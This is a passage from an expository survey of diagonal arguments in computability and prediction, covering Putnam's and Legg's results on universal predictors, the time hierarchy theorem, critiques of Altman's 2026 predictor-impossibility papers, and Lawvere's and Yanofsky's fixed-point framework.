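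The sequence alternates forever, and the rule never assigns the correct digit a probability above one half. The pattern is simple, but the rule can't detect it because it only counts digits, regardless of their order.

Suppose we improve the rule so that, whenever two or more digits have alternated from the start, it gives a probability of 9/10 to the digit that continues the pattern. The construction still begins 1, 0. The improved rule then gives 1 a probability of 9/10, so the third digit is 0. The digits no longer alternate, so Laplace's rule applies again and gives 1 a probability of 2/5 at the fourth position and 1/2 at the fifth. Both digits are therefore 1. The new sequence begins 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, and the improved rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above one half either.

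The program that generates each of these sequences contains a copy of the prediction rule, so it can compute the forecast without being given it.

Carnap replied that a definition need only cover laws of "finite span", in which each digit depends on a fixed number of digits just before it. One of Putnam's examples was a law about which colour occupies the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap said that no physicist would take such a law seriously. The alternating sequence has a finite span, so Laplace's rule fails even by this standard. But other predictors can succeed under this restriction. If the laws leave nothing to chance, a program can list them all and always use the first one that fits the data. The sequence that defeats this program is computable but follows no law of finite span, so the program does not have to cover it.

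Putnam believed that scientists escape the argument because they propose theories. They can adopt the earliest proposed theory that fits the data so far, and if anyone ever proposes the true one, they will eventually settle on it. Sterkenburg objects that this is a general design, which becomes a particular method only when one specifies which theories will be proposed and in what order. If a program can do that, Putnam's construction defeats the resulting method too. Probabilistic methods are in the same position, since they too can learn a pattern if it is among their starting hypotheses.

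Ray Solomonoff proposed a more ambitious predictor in 1964, and Leonid Levin later made it mathematically rigorous. It considers every program that could have produced the digits so far and gives shorter programs more weight. It learns every computable pattern, but no program can calculate its probabilities. A program can only produce rising estimates of the weight of each string of digits, without showing how close they are to the true value.

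Sterkenburg asks whether this weaker kind of computability might be enough. Diagonalising over partial programs only produces another partial program, and perhaps there is a class of learning methods with the same property, whose best member would be at least as good as any other possible method. Levin's class of weights seems to qualify. But the predicted probability that the next digit is 1 is the weight of the digits so far with a 1 appended, divided by the weight of the digits so far. The estimates of both weights may still rise, so their ratio may go up or down, and the predictions don't inherit the weights' steadily rising estimates. Putnam's argument then applies again, and Sterkenburg concludes that a universal learning machine is impossible. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reaches the same conclusion using a generalised form of Putnam's argument.

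### Legg's theorems

Putnam's argument does not show how complex a sequence must be to defeat a given predictor. Shane Legg addressed this question in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). A predictor in the paper is a total program that reads some digits of a sequence and guesses the next one. It can use unlimited time, memory and data, and it learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. Legg defines the complexity of a sequence as the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and defines the complexity of a predictor similarly.

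Legg first proves that for every predictor p there is a computable sequence, at most slightly more complex than p, on which p gets every digit wrong. The program that generates the sequence follows Putnam's construction and always writes the opposite of p's guess, so it consists of p and a fixed set of extra instructions. If those instructions take 200 bits, a 10,000-bit predictor fails on a sequence with a complexity of at most 10,200 bits. Guessing at random doesn't help p much. The program can estimate which digit p is less likely to guess and write that one, which leaves p with a success rate of about one half.

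A simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. One that always guesses 0 will learn any sequence that ends in endless 0s, however complicated its beginning. But a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity n or less must have a complexity of at least about n. If it were much simpler, the sequence that defeats it would be one of those it must learn. For example, if constructing that sequence from the predictor takes 200 bits of extra instructions, a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 10,000 must have a complexity of more than 9,800.

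Legg also shows that predictors only slightly longer than n bits can do this. Some programs of up to n bits stop printing after a while, and no general method can identify them all, so it isn't enough to run every program and copy one that fits the data. Legg's predictor also contains a number, h, which is how many of the programs print digits forever. After seeing k digits, it runs all the programs in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 digits. It then finds the first of these whose output matches the data and copies its next digit. At first, the h programs may include some that will later stop, but there are only finitely many of those, so eventually the h programs are exactly the ones that print forever. Writing h takes slightly more than n bits.

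Legg's third result is that a formal proof system that can express statements of the form "predictor p learns every sequence of complexity n or less" cannot prove any true statement of this form once n is large enough, although infinitely many exist. If it could, a program could go through the system's proofs one by one, stop at the first proof of such a statement, and output the predictor it names. This program needs only a description of the system and the number n, which takes about 20 bits to write when n is a million. The program would therefore be far shorter than n bits, but the predictor it outputs must have complexity of at least about n, so no program that short can produce it.

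Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable choices of system and programming language. The theorem assumes only that the system is consistent, but the proof also relies on the system never proving a false statement of this form.

We can still describe powerful predictors beyond this limit. For n = 2,000, h has fewer than 2²⁰⁰¹ possible values, and one of them gives a predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to 2,000. But if the limit is near 1,000, the system cannot prove that any particular value works. Legg infers that developing very general predictors must at some point become mainly experimental. Experiments could not guarantee that a value works either, since they test only finitely many digits.

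These theorems place no limit on running time, which affects what they imply in practice. Legg proves that for every n there is a sequence of complexity about n that no predictor shorter than n bits can learn. His construction uses a predictor that always follows whichever of the short predictors has made the fewest mistakes so far, and chooses each digit to differ from its prediction. Each digit therefore adds a mistake to the current leader's total, so all the totals grow without limit.

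Such sequences take an enormous amount of time to generate. Legg shows that one short predictor can learn a sequence if some program computes its nth digit in fewer than 2ⁿ steps for every n beyond some point. Any program that generates a sequence no short predictor can learn must therefore take at least 2ⁿ steps for infinitely many n, and 2ⁿ is already about 10³⁰ at the 100th digit. Defeating a single fast predictor takes much less time, because a program only has to run that predictor and reverse its guesses. Legg's predictor, however, is extremely slow. After n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps before guessing the next digit.

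## From 1965: what it costs to predict programs that run in limited time

Legg's predictors can run for any length of time, but real predictors and the programs they predict have limited time. With a time limit, the diagonal argument works only if the program that reverses the predictor's answer still finishes in time.

In *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, Hartmanis and Stearns (1965) worked out how much extra time is enough for the diagonal argument to work. They showed, roughly, that a sufficiently large increase in the time limit always lets programs solve problems that no program could solve within the old limit. Computer scientists call this result the time hierarchy theorem.

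### The theorem and its terms

The time limit is a function of the length of the input. A program runs within s(n) if it answers in at most s(n) steps on every input of n symbols. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains in a lecture that the theory doesn't use a fixed number, such as 10 million steps, because the results would then depend on arbitrary details of the machine.

Hartmanis and Stearns use Turing machines with any fixed number of tapes. If we ignore the time needed to read the input, doubling the time limit doesn't change what these machines can compute, because a machine with a larger alphabet can pack two symbols into each square and do the work of two steps in one.

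A machine must be able to time the larger limit, b(n). Hartmanis and Stearns call b "real-time countable" if some machine prints a 1 at steps b(1), b(2), b(3) and so on, and a 0 at every other step. Common functions such as n², 2ⁿ and n! qualify.

The 1965 theorem requires b(n) to outgrow the square of s(n). Hennie and Stearns (1966), in *Two-Tape Simulation of Multitape Turing Machines*, reduced this requirement with a faster method of simulation. Their version can be stated as follows:

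Suppose b is real-time countable, and s(n) × log₂ s(n) divided by b(n) approaches 0 as n grows. Then there is a yes-or-no question about strings that some machine answers within b(n) steps but no machine answers within s(n) steps.

For example, let s(n) be n² and b(n) be n³. The ratio is 2 log₂ n divided by n, which is about 0.02 when n is 1,000 and 0.00004 when n is a million. So machines can answer more questions in n³ steps than in n². This doesn't follow from the 1965 version, because the square of n² is n⁴, which grows faster than n³.

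### The proof

The proof adds a clock to the anti-interpreter. Number all the two-tape machines, and let Q be a machine that does the following with a string x of n binary digits:

1. Q reads x as a binary number and works out the instructions of machine number x.
2. Q simulates that machine on the input x, while a clock counts off b(n) steps.
3. If the simulation ends in time, Q returns the opposite answer. If the clock runs out first, Q returns 0.

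Q always stops within b(n) steps. Suppose some machine gives the same answers as Q within s(n) steps. Hennie and Stearns show that a two-tape machine could then give those answers within s(n) log₂ s(n) steps. Let k be the number of this two-tape machine. If Q has time to finish simulating machine k on input k, it returns the opposite answer, so the two machines disagree on that input.

Q may not finish in time if k is a short string, because it needs some steps to prepare and then several steps for each one it simulates. But zeros at the front of a binary number don't change its value, so 0k, 00k and so on also stand for machine k. As the string gets longer, the preparation specific to machine k and the number of steps Q needs for each simulated step stay the same, while b(n) outgrows s(n) log₂ s(n). Q therefore finishes in time on every sufficiently long version of k, and its answer there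 differs from machine k's.

Without a clock, Q would have no way to stop at the time limit. Aaronson describes bizarre, rapidly growing limits that complexity theorists devised in the early 1970s. For one such limit f, programs that take 2 to the power f(n) steps solve no more problems than programs that take f(n) steps. The extra time does not help because no program can count off the limit in the time allowed. Aaronson adds that such functions would not come up in ordinary life.

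### Simulating a million steps

One reason a general simulator can take longer than the program it simulates is that it has a fixed number of tapes but must imitate machines with any number. A one-tape simulator can store all the other machine's tapes side by side on its one tape, but it may have to pass over everything written so far to simulate each step. Since the written part can grow at every step, simulating n steps can take about n² steps, times a constant.

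Hennie and Stearns avoid most of this work with a second tape and a better way of storing symbols. Their simulator has a "home" column for the symbols that the simulated machine is about to read. Each side of this column has storage areas of 1, 2, 4, 8 columns and so on, with some spare room in each area. When the simulated machine moves along a tape, the simulator moves the next symbol into the home column. The spare room usually lets it do this by rearranging only the nearest areas.

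A rearrangement that reaches the ith area takes about 2ⁱ steps, times a constant. It can happen only about once every 2ⁱ⁻² simulated steps, because the smaller areas have to fill up or empty first. In a million-step run, all the rearrangements of one size therefore take at most about a million steps, times a constant. There are about 20 sizes, since log₂ of a million is about 20, so the total is at most about 20 million steps, times a constant that depends on the simulated machine but not on how long it runs.

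Ordinary computers can do better because they can go directly to any place in memory. Cook and Reckhow (1973), in *Time Bounded Random Access Machines*, compared machines of this type that have a fixed program with ones that read their program from memory. The speeds differ by at most a constant factor, so a general simulator does not need the extra factor of 20. If the constant were 10 in every case, simulating a million steps would cost:

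| Simulator | Cost of n steps | Cost of a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| One tape | 10 × n² | 10 trillion |
| Two tapes | 10 × n log₂ n | 200 million |
| Direct access to memory | 10 × n | 10 million |

Faster simulation also lets the diagonal argument work with a smaller increase in the time limit. *The Linear Time Hierarchy Theorems for Abstract State Machines and RAMs* discusses models of computation, some of them devised by the computer scientist Neil Jones, in which multiplying the time limit by a suitable constant is enough to let programs solve more problems.

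Suppose an anti-interpreter needs fewer than 10,000 steps to copy its input and reverse the predictor's answer. Then a predictor that covers every program that finishes within a million steps must sometimes take more than 990,000 steps, whether or not it simulates the program. If it always answered within 990,000 steps, its anti-interpreter would finish within a million, and the predictor would be wrong about what the anti-interpreter does with its own code.

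This argument could fail for a very long predictor. If the predictor contained an enormous table of stored answers, copying a code that includes the table might take more than 10,000 steps. The time hierarchy theorem avoids this problem by letting the inputs grow, so that the length of any one predictor eventually becomes negligible.

### A predictor with more time

With enough extra time, a simulator can predict every program in a time-limited class. In this example, a two-tape simulator allowed 200 million steps correctly predicts every million-step program on every input. A program that runs this simulator and reverses its answer takes too long to belong to the million-step class. The time limits also determine which side can finish its calculation, the problem Lewis and Richardson found unsolved in Scriven's contest between predictor and chooser.

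But the simulator itself belongs to a larger class of programs, with a limit of 200 million steps or slightly more. It can't cover that class, because the class includes the program that reverses its answers, and the simulator is wrong about that program. A second simulator could cover the larger class in about 55 billion steps, if the constant is still 10, but it would fail in the same way on its own class.

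This series has no last member. Hartmanis and Stearns prove that for every computable time limit there is a computable sequence of 0s and 1s that no machine can print within that limit. No computable time limit is therefore long enough for a predictor to handle all of these classes, although each class has a limit that is long enough for it.

Even if we know that a predictor works for a class of programs, we can't always tell whether a given program belongs to that class. For a single input, we can run the program and see whether it finishes in time. But Hartmanis and Stearns show that no general method can decide whether any machine could print a given machine's infinite sequence within a given time limit.

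The proof uses a machine, built from any program M, that prints 0s for as long as M runs. If M stops, the machine switches to the digits of a sequence that no machine can print within the time limit. The whole output is then also too hard to print within the limit, because changing finitely many digits at the start doesn't make a sequence easier. If M never stops, the machine prints only 0s, which is easy to do in time. A method for deciding whether a machine's output can be printed within the limit would therefore solve the halting problem.

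### Halting within a time limit

Adding a time limit makes the halting problem solvable, because running a program for T steps shows whether it halts within T steps. The remaining question is whether there is a faster way.

Aaronson uses a version in which the limit depends on the program's length. The problem is to decide whether a program n bits long halts within n^2.5 steps when given its own code as input. For a 10,000-bit program, the limit is 10 billion steps. Simulating the program gives the answer in about n^2.5 log n steps, which is less than n³ for large n.

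Suppose a program R could always answer this question in n² steps, which would be only 100 million for a code of that length. We can use R as the predictor in the program from the halting proof, which does the opposite of what its predictor returns. We add enough unused instructions to make n large, then run the program on its own code. If R returns "yes", the program never halts. If R returns "no", it halts after about n² steps, well within n^2.5, so R is wrong in both cases.

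The same argument rules out any method that leaves this program enough time to act before the limit. So in the worst case, deciding whether a program halts within T steps takes nearly as long as running it for T steps.

The worst case may be rare, however. The proof with Q shows only that each machine that is too fast is wrong about one string of each sufficiently large length, namely its own number with zeros in front. At length 100, that is one string in about 10³⁰. The machine may also be wrong about many others.

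There are shortcuts for predicting what many programs will do. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes at least a million steps. Anyone who recognises what it does can get the same answer, 500,000,500,000, by multiplying 1,000,000 by 1,000,001 and dividing by 2. They can also tell from the number of rounds in its loop that it will halt, and roughly when. The language models that did well in the software-checking competition likewise predicted whether programs would halt, without running them.

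Aaronson explains Blum's speedup theorem of 1967, by which some functions have no fastest program. If a program computes such a function in f(n) steps, another computes it in about log f(n) steps once n is large enough. The proof defines the function by simulating programs from a list. If a program would compute the function too quickly, the proof makes the function's answer the opposite of the program's and crosses the program off. A program that stores the early part of this list can skip the simulations that produced it. Storing more of the list makes the program even faster on large inputs.

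It is also hard to know in advance which problems lack shortcuts. Many researchers believed the exponential-time hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve a standard type of logical puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of variables. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) report on their blog, *Computational Complexity*, that OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026 that the hypothesis is false. The time hierarchy theorem doesn't rest on any such hypothesis, but the problems it proves hard were constructed for that purpose.

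### Two predictor-impossibility papers from 2026

In *Fixed Points, a Predictor-Impossibility Theorem, and Applications* (2026), Tom Altman of the University of Colorado Denver proposes a theorem that no program can produce a correct predictor for every machine in a numbered list. Machine i receives strings of a fixed length, which depends on i, and has a limited number of steps for each. Its predictor must determine which of these strings the machine does not accept.

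This conclusion is false under the paper's own assumption that every machine halts on all its strings. There are only finitely many strings of a given length, so a program can run machine i on all of them and reverse the answers. (If the machine accepts none of them, the paper's definition requires the predictor to return "no" every time, which the program can also do.)

The proof reaches a contradiction because it assumes that every machine on the list halts, but also applies Kleene's recursion theorem to the list, which requires the list to include every program, even those that never halt. No list can meet both conditions. The proof works if it drops the assumption that the machines halt and requires the predictors to be total, but it then concerns programs without a time limit and adds nothing to the results that followed from Turing's work.

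An August version, *A Predictor-Impossibility Theorem and Applications* (Altman, 2026), proves a weaker but true statement: the set of strings that machine i accepts within its limit never equals the set that it doesn't accept. This is the reversal step from the 1965 proof, without the simulation. It shows that machine i cannot be its own predictor, but a different machine with more time can run machine i up to its limit and reverse the answer, as Q does.

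Altman nevertheless treats the statement as ruling out every predictor, and infers that a problem called MIS cannot be solved in polynomial time, that is, within a limit such as n² or n³. MIS is the problem of deciding whether a list contains any string that machine i does not accept. Since a correct "yes" is quick to check, the inference would prove that P does not equal NP, meaning that some problems take much longer to solve than their solutions take to check.

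The inference fails, and the paper's own estimates support the opposite conclusion about MIS. Altman calculates that checking one string takes at most about q log q steps, where q is the length of the whole list. The list contains at most q strings, so a program can check them all in about q² log q steps, which is polynomial time.

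## 1969: the common form of the argument and its conditions

Altman's first proof failed because it combined two conditions that no list of machines can meet together. Such errors are easier to spot with a general statement of the diagonal argument that lists all of the argument's conditions. The mathematician F. William Lawvere published one in 1969. *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* (Lawvere, 2006) is a reprint with a new commentary. In it, he explains that he wanted to "demystify" Gödel's incompleteness theorem and a related theorem about truth by deriving both from simple algebra.

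The theorem is easiest to state for tables. A set A labels both the rows and the columns, and a set B contains the values that can appear in the cells. E(a, x) is the entry in row a and column x, so each row is a function from A to B. The theorem is as follows:

If the rows of E include every function from A to B, then every function from B to B has a fixed point.

To prove it, take any function g from B to B:

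1. Let h(x) = g(E(x, x)), which is a function from A to B.
2. The rows include every such function, so h is some row a, and E(a, x) = h(x) for every x.
3. In particular, E(a, a) = h(a).
4. By line 1, h(a) = g(E(a, a)), so g leaves the value E(a, a) unchanged.

Diagonal arguments use the contrapositive of the theorem. If some function g on B has no fixed point, the rows of E can't include every function from A to B, and h is one of the missing functions. In Cantor's table, g swaps m and w. In the proof about total interpreters, E is the interpreter u, g adds 1, and h is the anti-interpreter d.

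As Higuchi points out, the proof uses only one row for each g, the one that matches h. It makes no difference whether the table includes the other functions. A predictor meant to cover only a few programs therefore also fails if its own anti-interpreter is one of them.

### From sets to categories

For plain sets, a complete table exists only when every cell has the same value. If B has two different values, b and c, the function g that sends b to c and everything else to b has no fixed point.

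The theorem becomes more useful when only some functions are allowed, such as those that programs can compute. The function g just described may then be unavailable, and a complete table may exist. Lawvere covers all such cases with categories. A category consists of objects and maps between them. Following one map by another gives a third map, and each object has a map that changes nothing. Sets with all functions form a category, and so do sets of numbers with only the computable functions.

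The objects of a category need not have elements, so Lawvere uses "points" instead. A point of A is a map into A from an object that serves as a one-element set. In the category of sets, such a map picks out an element of A. Lawvere's condition on the table, "weak point-surjectivity", is that for every map f from A to B there is a point a of A such that E(a, x) = f(x) for every point x of A.

The condition is weak because different maps can agree at every point. In an example from Higuchi, each object is a set with a built-in symmetry, and maps must respect the symmetry. One object has three elements, and its symmetry swaps two and fixes the third. The symmetry of a one-element set fixes its only element, so a map from that set can only pick the third element. Two maps that agree on the third element agree at every point but may differ on the other two elements.

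The general theorem is that if a category has pairs of objects, and a table E in it meets this condition, then every map from B to B has a fixed point. The four-line proof still works. Lawvere first proved the theorem for "cartesian closed" categories, in which the maps from A to B form an object, and then derived the version with pairs from that result by an elaborate detour, which he called "somewhat ridiculous" because a direct proof is just as simple.

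The argument requires a table that contains every function, not just one that comes close to each. The nLab page *Lawvere's fixed point theorem* gives an example in which the inputs are whole numbers and the values are points on a circle. We can list rows so that, for any sequence of points on the circle, some row matches as many of its first entries as we like, as closely as we like. But turning every diagonal entry by a quarter of a circle gives a sequence that equals no row, because a quarter turn moves every point.

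Lawvere's main application is to formal theories such as arithmetic. The values are sentences, and two sentences count as the same value if the theory proves them equivalent. If the theory is consistent, negation changes every value, because no sentence is provably equivalent to its own negation. Numbers label the rows and columns, and the entry in row c and column a is the sentence formed by putting the number a into the formula with code c.

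Suppose the theory had a formula with two blanks that expressed this table. Putting the same number in both blanks and adding "not" would give a formula with one blank. That formula would have a code, so it would be one of the rows, and negation would have a fixed point. A consistent theory therefore has no such formula. If the theory can also describe how to put a number into a formula, the same reasoning leads to Alfred Tarski's theorem that the theory cannot define truth for its own sentences.

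### Yanofsky's unification

Yanofsky thought that too many people had overlooked Lawvere's paper. In *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points* (2003), Yanofsky restates the theorem in terms of sets and functions and shows that many known results and paradoxes have the same form. These are five of them:

| Result | Entry in row a, column x | Missing row |
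|---|---|---|
| Cantor's theorem | 1 if the number x is in the ath set | Numbers n that are not in the nth set |
| Russell's paradox | 1 if the set x is a member of the set a | Sets that are not members of themselves |
| Grelling's paradox | 1 if the adjective a describes the adjective x | Adjectives that do not describe themselves |
| A language no machine recognises | 1 if machine a accepts the xth string | Strings whose own machine does not accept them |
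| Richard's paradox | The xth digit of the number that the ath English sentence describes | The number whose nth digit is 9 minus the nth digit of the nth number |

In the first four examples, the entry is 0 when the condition does not hold, and g swaps 0 and 1. In Richard's paradox, g replaces each digit i with 9 − i, which changes every digit. In Grelling's paradox, the word "short" describes itself, but "monosyllabic" does not.

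Other results use the theorem in its original direction to produce a fixed point. They include Kleene's recursion theorem and the lemma behind Gödel's theorem. By this lemma, for every property of codes that a theory can express, there is a sentence that the theory proves equivalent to the claim that the sentence's own code has the property. Applying the lemma to the property of having no proof gives Gödel's sentence.

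Rohit Parikh constructed a sentence that is true exactly when it has no proof shorter than n symbols, where n can be huge. The theory can prove this sentence by checking every shorter candidate proof, but the resulting proof is very long. There is, however, a short proof that the sentence is provable. If it had no proof at all, it would have no short one, so it would be true, and checking the shorter candidates would prove it after all.

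For this lemma, Yanofsky labels the rows and columns with groups of provably equivalent formulas. An example from Higuchi shows why this doesn't quite work. Two equivalent formulas can have different codes, say n and m. The formula "x = n" is true of the first code and false of the second, so the cell for that formula and this group has no single entry. Using codes as labels solves the problem. Tables of programs also need codes as labels, because a program can give different outputs for the codes of two programs that behave alike.

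Yanofsky also worried that leaving out category theory might be a mistake. Roberts, in *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument*, shows that leaving it out loses almost nothing, because Lawvere's theorem depends only on what maps do at points. Points can be treated as elements of ordinary sets, provided that we consider only the permitted functions between those sets.

### A checklist

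Let E be a proposed table for a family of functions, such as those that a certain class of programs computes. The diagonal argument shows that E lacks a member of the family if four conditions hold:

1. The rows and the inputs share one set of codes.
2. The family allows an input to be copied.
3. The family is closed under running E on the diagonal and then applying g.
4. The function g has no fixed point and lies in the family.

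Programs that take numbers as inputs share codes in this way, because their codes are numbers too. Yanofsky proves that the argument also works without exact sharing, as long as some function β assigns a row to each input and leaves no row out. The missing row is then h(x) = g(E(β(x), x)). If h were row a, we could choose an input x with β(x) = a, and g would leave E(a, x) unchanged.

For example, let β(0) = 0 and β(x) = x − 1 for every other x. The anti-interpreter for u now returns u(β(x), x) + 1. If its code is k, then on input k + 1 it returns u(k, k + 1) + 1, but u gives its output as u(k, k + 1). A rule that stopped programs from receiving their own codes as inputs would not prevent this error. The machine Q in the time hierarchy theorem relies on a similar function, because many strings with different numbers of leading zeros stand for the same machine.

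Yanofsky asks whether self-reference matters, given that the argument doesn't need the diagonal. Self-reference still plays some part here, because on input k + 1 the anti-interpreter runs u on its own code, k, even though it wasn't given k as input.

Some tables have too many rows for any such β. Suppose the inputs are the positions 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the table has one row for every infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, labeled by the sequence itself. This table is complete, but the diagonal argument doesn't apply to it because any function that assigns a sequence to each position leaves some sequences out. Some languages with typed codes also fail the condition of shared codes, though for a different reason.

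### Universal simulators

With physical systems, the rows and the inputs may be different kinds of thing. *An Invitation to Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond* (Gonda and De les Coves, 2024) compares Turing machines with spin systems, which are simple physical models made of many interacting parts called spins. Each row of the table is a spin system, each input is an assignment of values to the spins, and each entry is the resulting energy. A spin system cannot take another spin system as its input, so the table has no obvious diagonal.

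Gonda and De les Coves get around this with a simulator, which takes a program and an input and returns a system together with a new input for it. A simulator is universal if, for every system, some program makes it reproduce that system's behaviour on every input. A universal Turing machine gives a simulator that always returns that same machine, with the program and the input combined into its new input. Universal spin models, however, need infinitely many spin systems, because any finite collection has a largest number of energy levels and cannot reproduce a system with more.

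Suppose that a universal simulator uses the same objects as programs and inputs, and that some function g on the behaviours has no fixed point. Let E(p, x) be the simulator's behaviour on program p and input x. These behaviours form a table with a row for each program and a column for each input. By Lawvere's theorem, applying g to the diagonal entries E(x, x) gives a row that the table lacks. Every system matches some row of the table, so no system behaves like the missing row. Gonda and De les Coves summarise the result by saying that negation and universality together imply "unreachability", meaning that there is a pattern of behaviour that no system produces.

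They also use the theorem to rule out simulators. In the table with a row for every sequence of 0s and 1s, every behaviour is reachable, and swapping 0 and 1 has no fixed point. So no universal simulator for this table can use the positions as its programs, which is another form of Cantor's theorem. *A Framework for Universality in Physics, Computer Science, and Beyond* (Gonda, Reinhart and colleagues, 2023) gives the full proofs and also shows that no total Turing machine is universal. These results were already known, but the theorem also implies, more generally, that the diagonal argument still works when systems and inputs are kept separate, as long as inputs can serve as programs for a universal simulator.

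### Copying an input

A small class of programs shows why copying matters. Suppose that programs can add whole numbers but must use each input exactly once. With one input, x, such a program returns x + c for some fixed number c, and with two inputs, x and y, it returns x + y + c. Let c be the code of the program that returns x + c.

The program that returns x + y is then an interpreter for every one-input program in the class. It always halts and is itself in the class. Programs in the class can also add 1, which changes every number. But the anti-interpreter would have to return x + x + 1, which uses x twice. No program in the class can compute the same values another way, because x + x + 1 increases by 2 when x goes from 0 to 1, while every x + c increases by 1.

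Linear logic restricts copying in a similar way, since a proof in it must normally use each assumption exactly once. Higuchi concludes that the diagonal proof can't be carried out in a system without copying. Such a system may still be unable to interpret itself for some other reason.

Roberts shows that the argument requires little else from Lawvere's notion of pairs, and in particular that it doesn't require discarding anything. His example uses functions on countably infinite sets that are finite-to-one, so each value comes from only finitely many inputs. The function that returns the first member of a pair isn't finite-to-one, because infinitely many pairs have the same first member. Lawvere's theorem requires this function, so it doesn't apply directly. But if F(a, x) is finite-to-one, then so is F(x, x) + 1, and no row of F equals it. The usual argument still works because inputs can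 be copied within this family of functions, even though they can't always be discarded.

Similar evidence comes from combinatory logic, a formal system in which any expression can act on any other. Raymond Smullyan asked whether two basic operations, one that chains expressions and one that copies them, are enough to build an expression that finds a fixed point for every other expression. Richard Statman showed that they are by constructing one.

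### Closure

The primitive recursive programs meet the closure condition, so their interpreter must lie outside the class. A class of programs limited to a million steps may not meet it, because the anti-interpreter can exceed the limit even when the predictor does not.

Russell's paradox shows what can happen when people assume closure without proof. Early set theory allowed every describable collection to be a set, so the sets that are not members of themselves would form a set with a row in the table of membership. But then the swap of 0 and 1 would have a fixed point, which is impossible. Mathematicians responded by restricting which collections are sets. Yanofsky compares this to the puzzle of a village barber who shaves exactly those who don't shave themselves, whose solution is that no such village exists.

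The diagonal argument by itself shows only that we cannot have a complete table, closure, and a function without a fixed point all at once. For total programs, we can prove closure by writing the anti-interpreter, so the table cannot be complete. For sets, the membership table is already part of set theory, so closure fails instead.

Yanofsky leaves two paradoxes unresolved, and in both the closure condition probably fails. One is Richard's, in which the number missing from the table seems to have an English description, the one in the table above. If that description were kth in the list, the number's kth digit would have to equal 9 minus itself, which is impossible. The description depends on the phrase "the nth English sentence that describes a number", which may have no exact meaning in English. Turing found a similar error in the argument about β, the swapped diagonal of the computable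 sequences. That argument assumed that a machine could pick out the right codes.

The other is an apparent proof of every sentence S. It uses a sentence C that is equivalent to "if C is true, then S". Assuming C leads to S, which proves "if C is true, then S". That is equivalent to C, so C is true and S follows. Yanofsky suspects that the lemma needs a restriction on the formulas it covers, but Tarski's theorem already supplies one. To build C with the lemma, the theory needs a formula that takes the code of any sentence and expresses that the sentence is true, and a consistent theory has no such formula.

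### A function that changes every value

A class can also let programs copy their inputs but contain no program that changes every value. Suppose that programs, instead of adding, return the largest of their inputs and a fixed number c, and may use an input more than once. A one-input program then returns the larger of x and c, and a two-input program returns the largest of x, y and c. If c is again the code of the one-input program, the program that returns the larger of x and y interprets every one-input program.

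On the diagonal, this interpreter returns the larger of x and x, which is x. The class already contains a program that does this, the one with c = 0. The class is closed and has its own total interpreter. The diagonal argument fails because every one-input program has fixed points. For example, the program with c = 5 leaves 5 and all larger numbers unchanged.

People often try to escape the argument by adding an extra value for difficult cases, but this works only if the family can't react to the new value. Some philosophers have tried to avoid the liar paradox by calling sentences such as "I am lying" meaningless instead of true or false. Yanofsky replies with a sentence that describes itself as false or meaningless. The corresponding g turns "true" into "false" and turns both "false" and "meaningless" into "true", so it has no fixed point among the three values. For the same reason, answering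 "unknown" did not help F predict D in the opening example.

"Runs forever" differs from other outcomes because no program can reliably detect it, as Turing's universal machine showed. Suppose a program acts on the result of another program, and its behaviour depends only on that result. If it has to wait for the result, it runs forever whenever the other program does, so "runs forever" is a fixed point. If it can answer without waiting, it always gives the same answer, v, so v is a fixed point. Therefore, no such program changes every outcome.

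Higuchi describes a complete table with infinitely many values, in which the rows, inputs and values are all sets of whole numbers. Each number in a row's label encodes an instruction to output one number if the input contains certain others. For example, 14 stands for "always output 4", and 98 for "output 7 if the input contains 1 and 2". The set {14, 98} therefore returns {4} on the input {1, 3} and {4, 7} on the input {1, 2, 3}. Given itself as input, the set returns {4}, because it contains neither 1 nor 2.

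The family consists of every function in which each number in the output depends on finitely many numbers in the input, and adding numbers to the input never removes any from the output. Each of these functions has a row. The function that returns all the numbers missing from its input changes every set, but it is not in the family, because adding a number to the input removes that number from the output.

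By Lawvere's theorem, every function in the family has a fixed point. One example is the function that adds 1 to every member of a set and then includes 0. Applying it repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives {0}, then {0, 1}, then {0, 1, 2} and so on. Its fixed point is the set of all whole numbers.

### Continuous functions

Every continuous function from the interval [0, 1] to itself also leaves at least one value unchanged. Replacing x with 1 − x, the natural counterpart of swapping 0 and 1, leaves 1/2 unchanged. The graph of any such function starts on or above the line y = x and ends on or below it, so it must meet the line at a fixed point. Probabilities lie in the same interval, so randomised answers, such as those of reflective oracles, can avoid the contradiction.

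L. E. J. Brouwer's fixed point theorem extends this to discs, solid balls and their higher-dimensional counterparts. It would follow immediately from Lawvere's theorem if there were a complete table of continuous functions with values in the ball. McCallum (2020) explores this route in *Brouwer fixed point theorem as a corollary of Lawvere*. He uses the same labels for the rows and the inputs, but with a finer notion of closeness for the rows. This makes it easier for the table to be continuous, but the diagonal uses each label as both a row and an input. According to Higuchi, the derivation therefore needs a further condition to ensure that the function built from the diagonal is still continuous under the coarser notion.

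A complete table may not exist even when no g can refute it. Suppose that E is continuous and that its rows, inputs and values all come from [0, 1]. By a standard theorem, there is a distance, say 0.01, such that moving the input by less than this changes the entry by less than 1/2 in every row. But some continuous function climbs from 0 to 1 while its input moves by only 0.005, so it can't be a row of E. However small the distance is, some continuous function is steep enough to be ruled out in the same way. So no complete table of this kind exists, although this can't be proved by the diagonal argument.

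## 1987 to 2025: agents that predict each other, and randomised answers

In rock-paper-scissors, two players choose a move at the same time, and each could win by knowing the other's choice. Suppose players A and B predict each other perfectly and each plays the winning reply. If B is going to play rock, A plays paper. But B predicts the paper and plays scissors instead of rock. The same problem arises from any starting move, because each player's move would have to beat the other's. So at most one of them can predict the other perfectly and play the winning reply.

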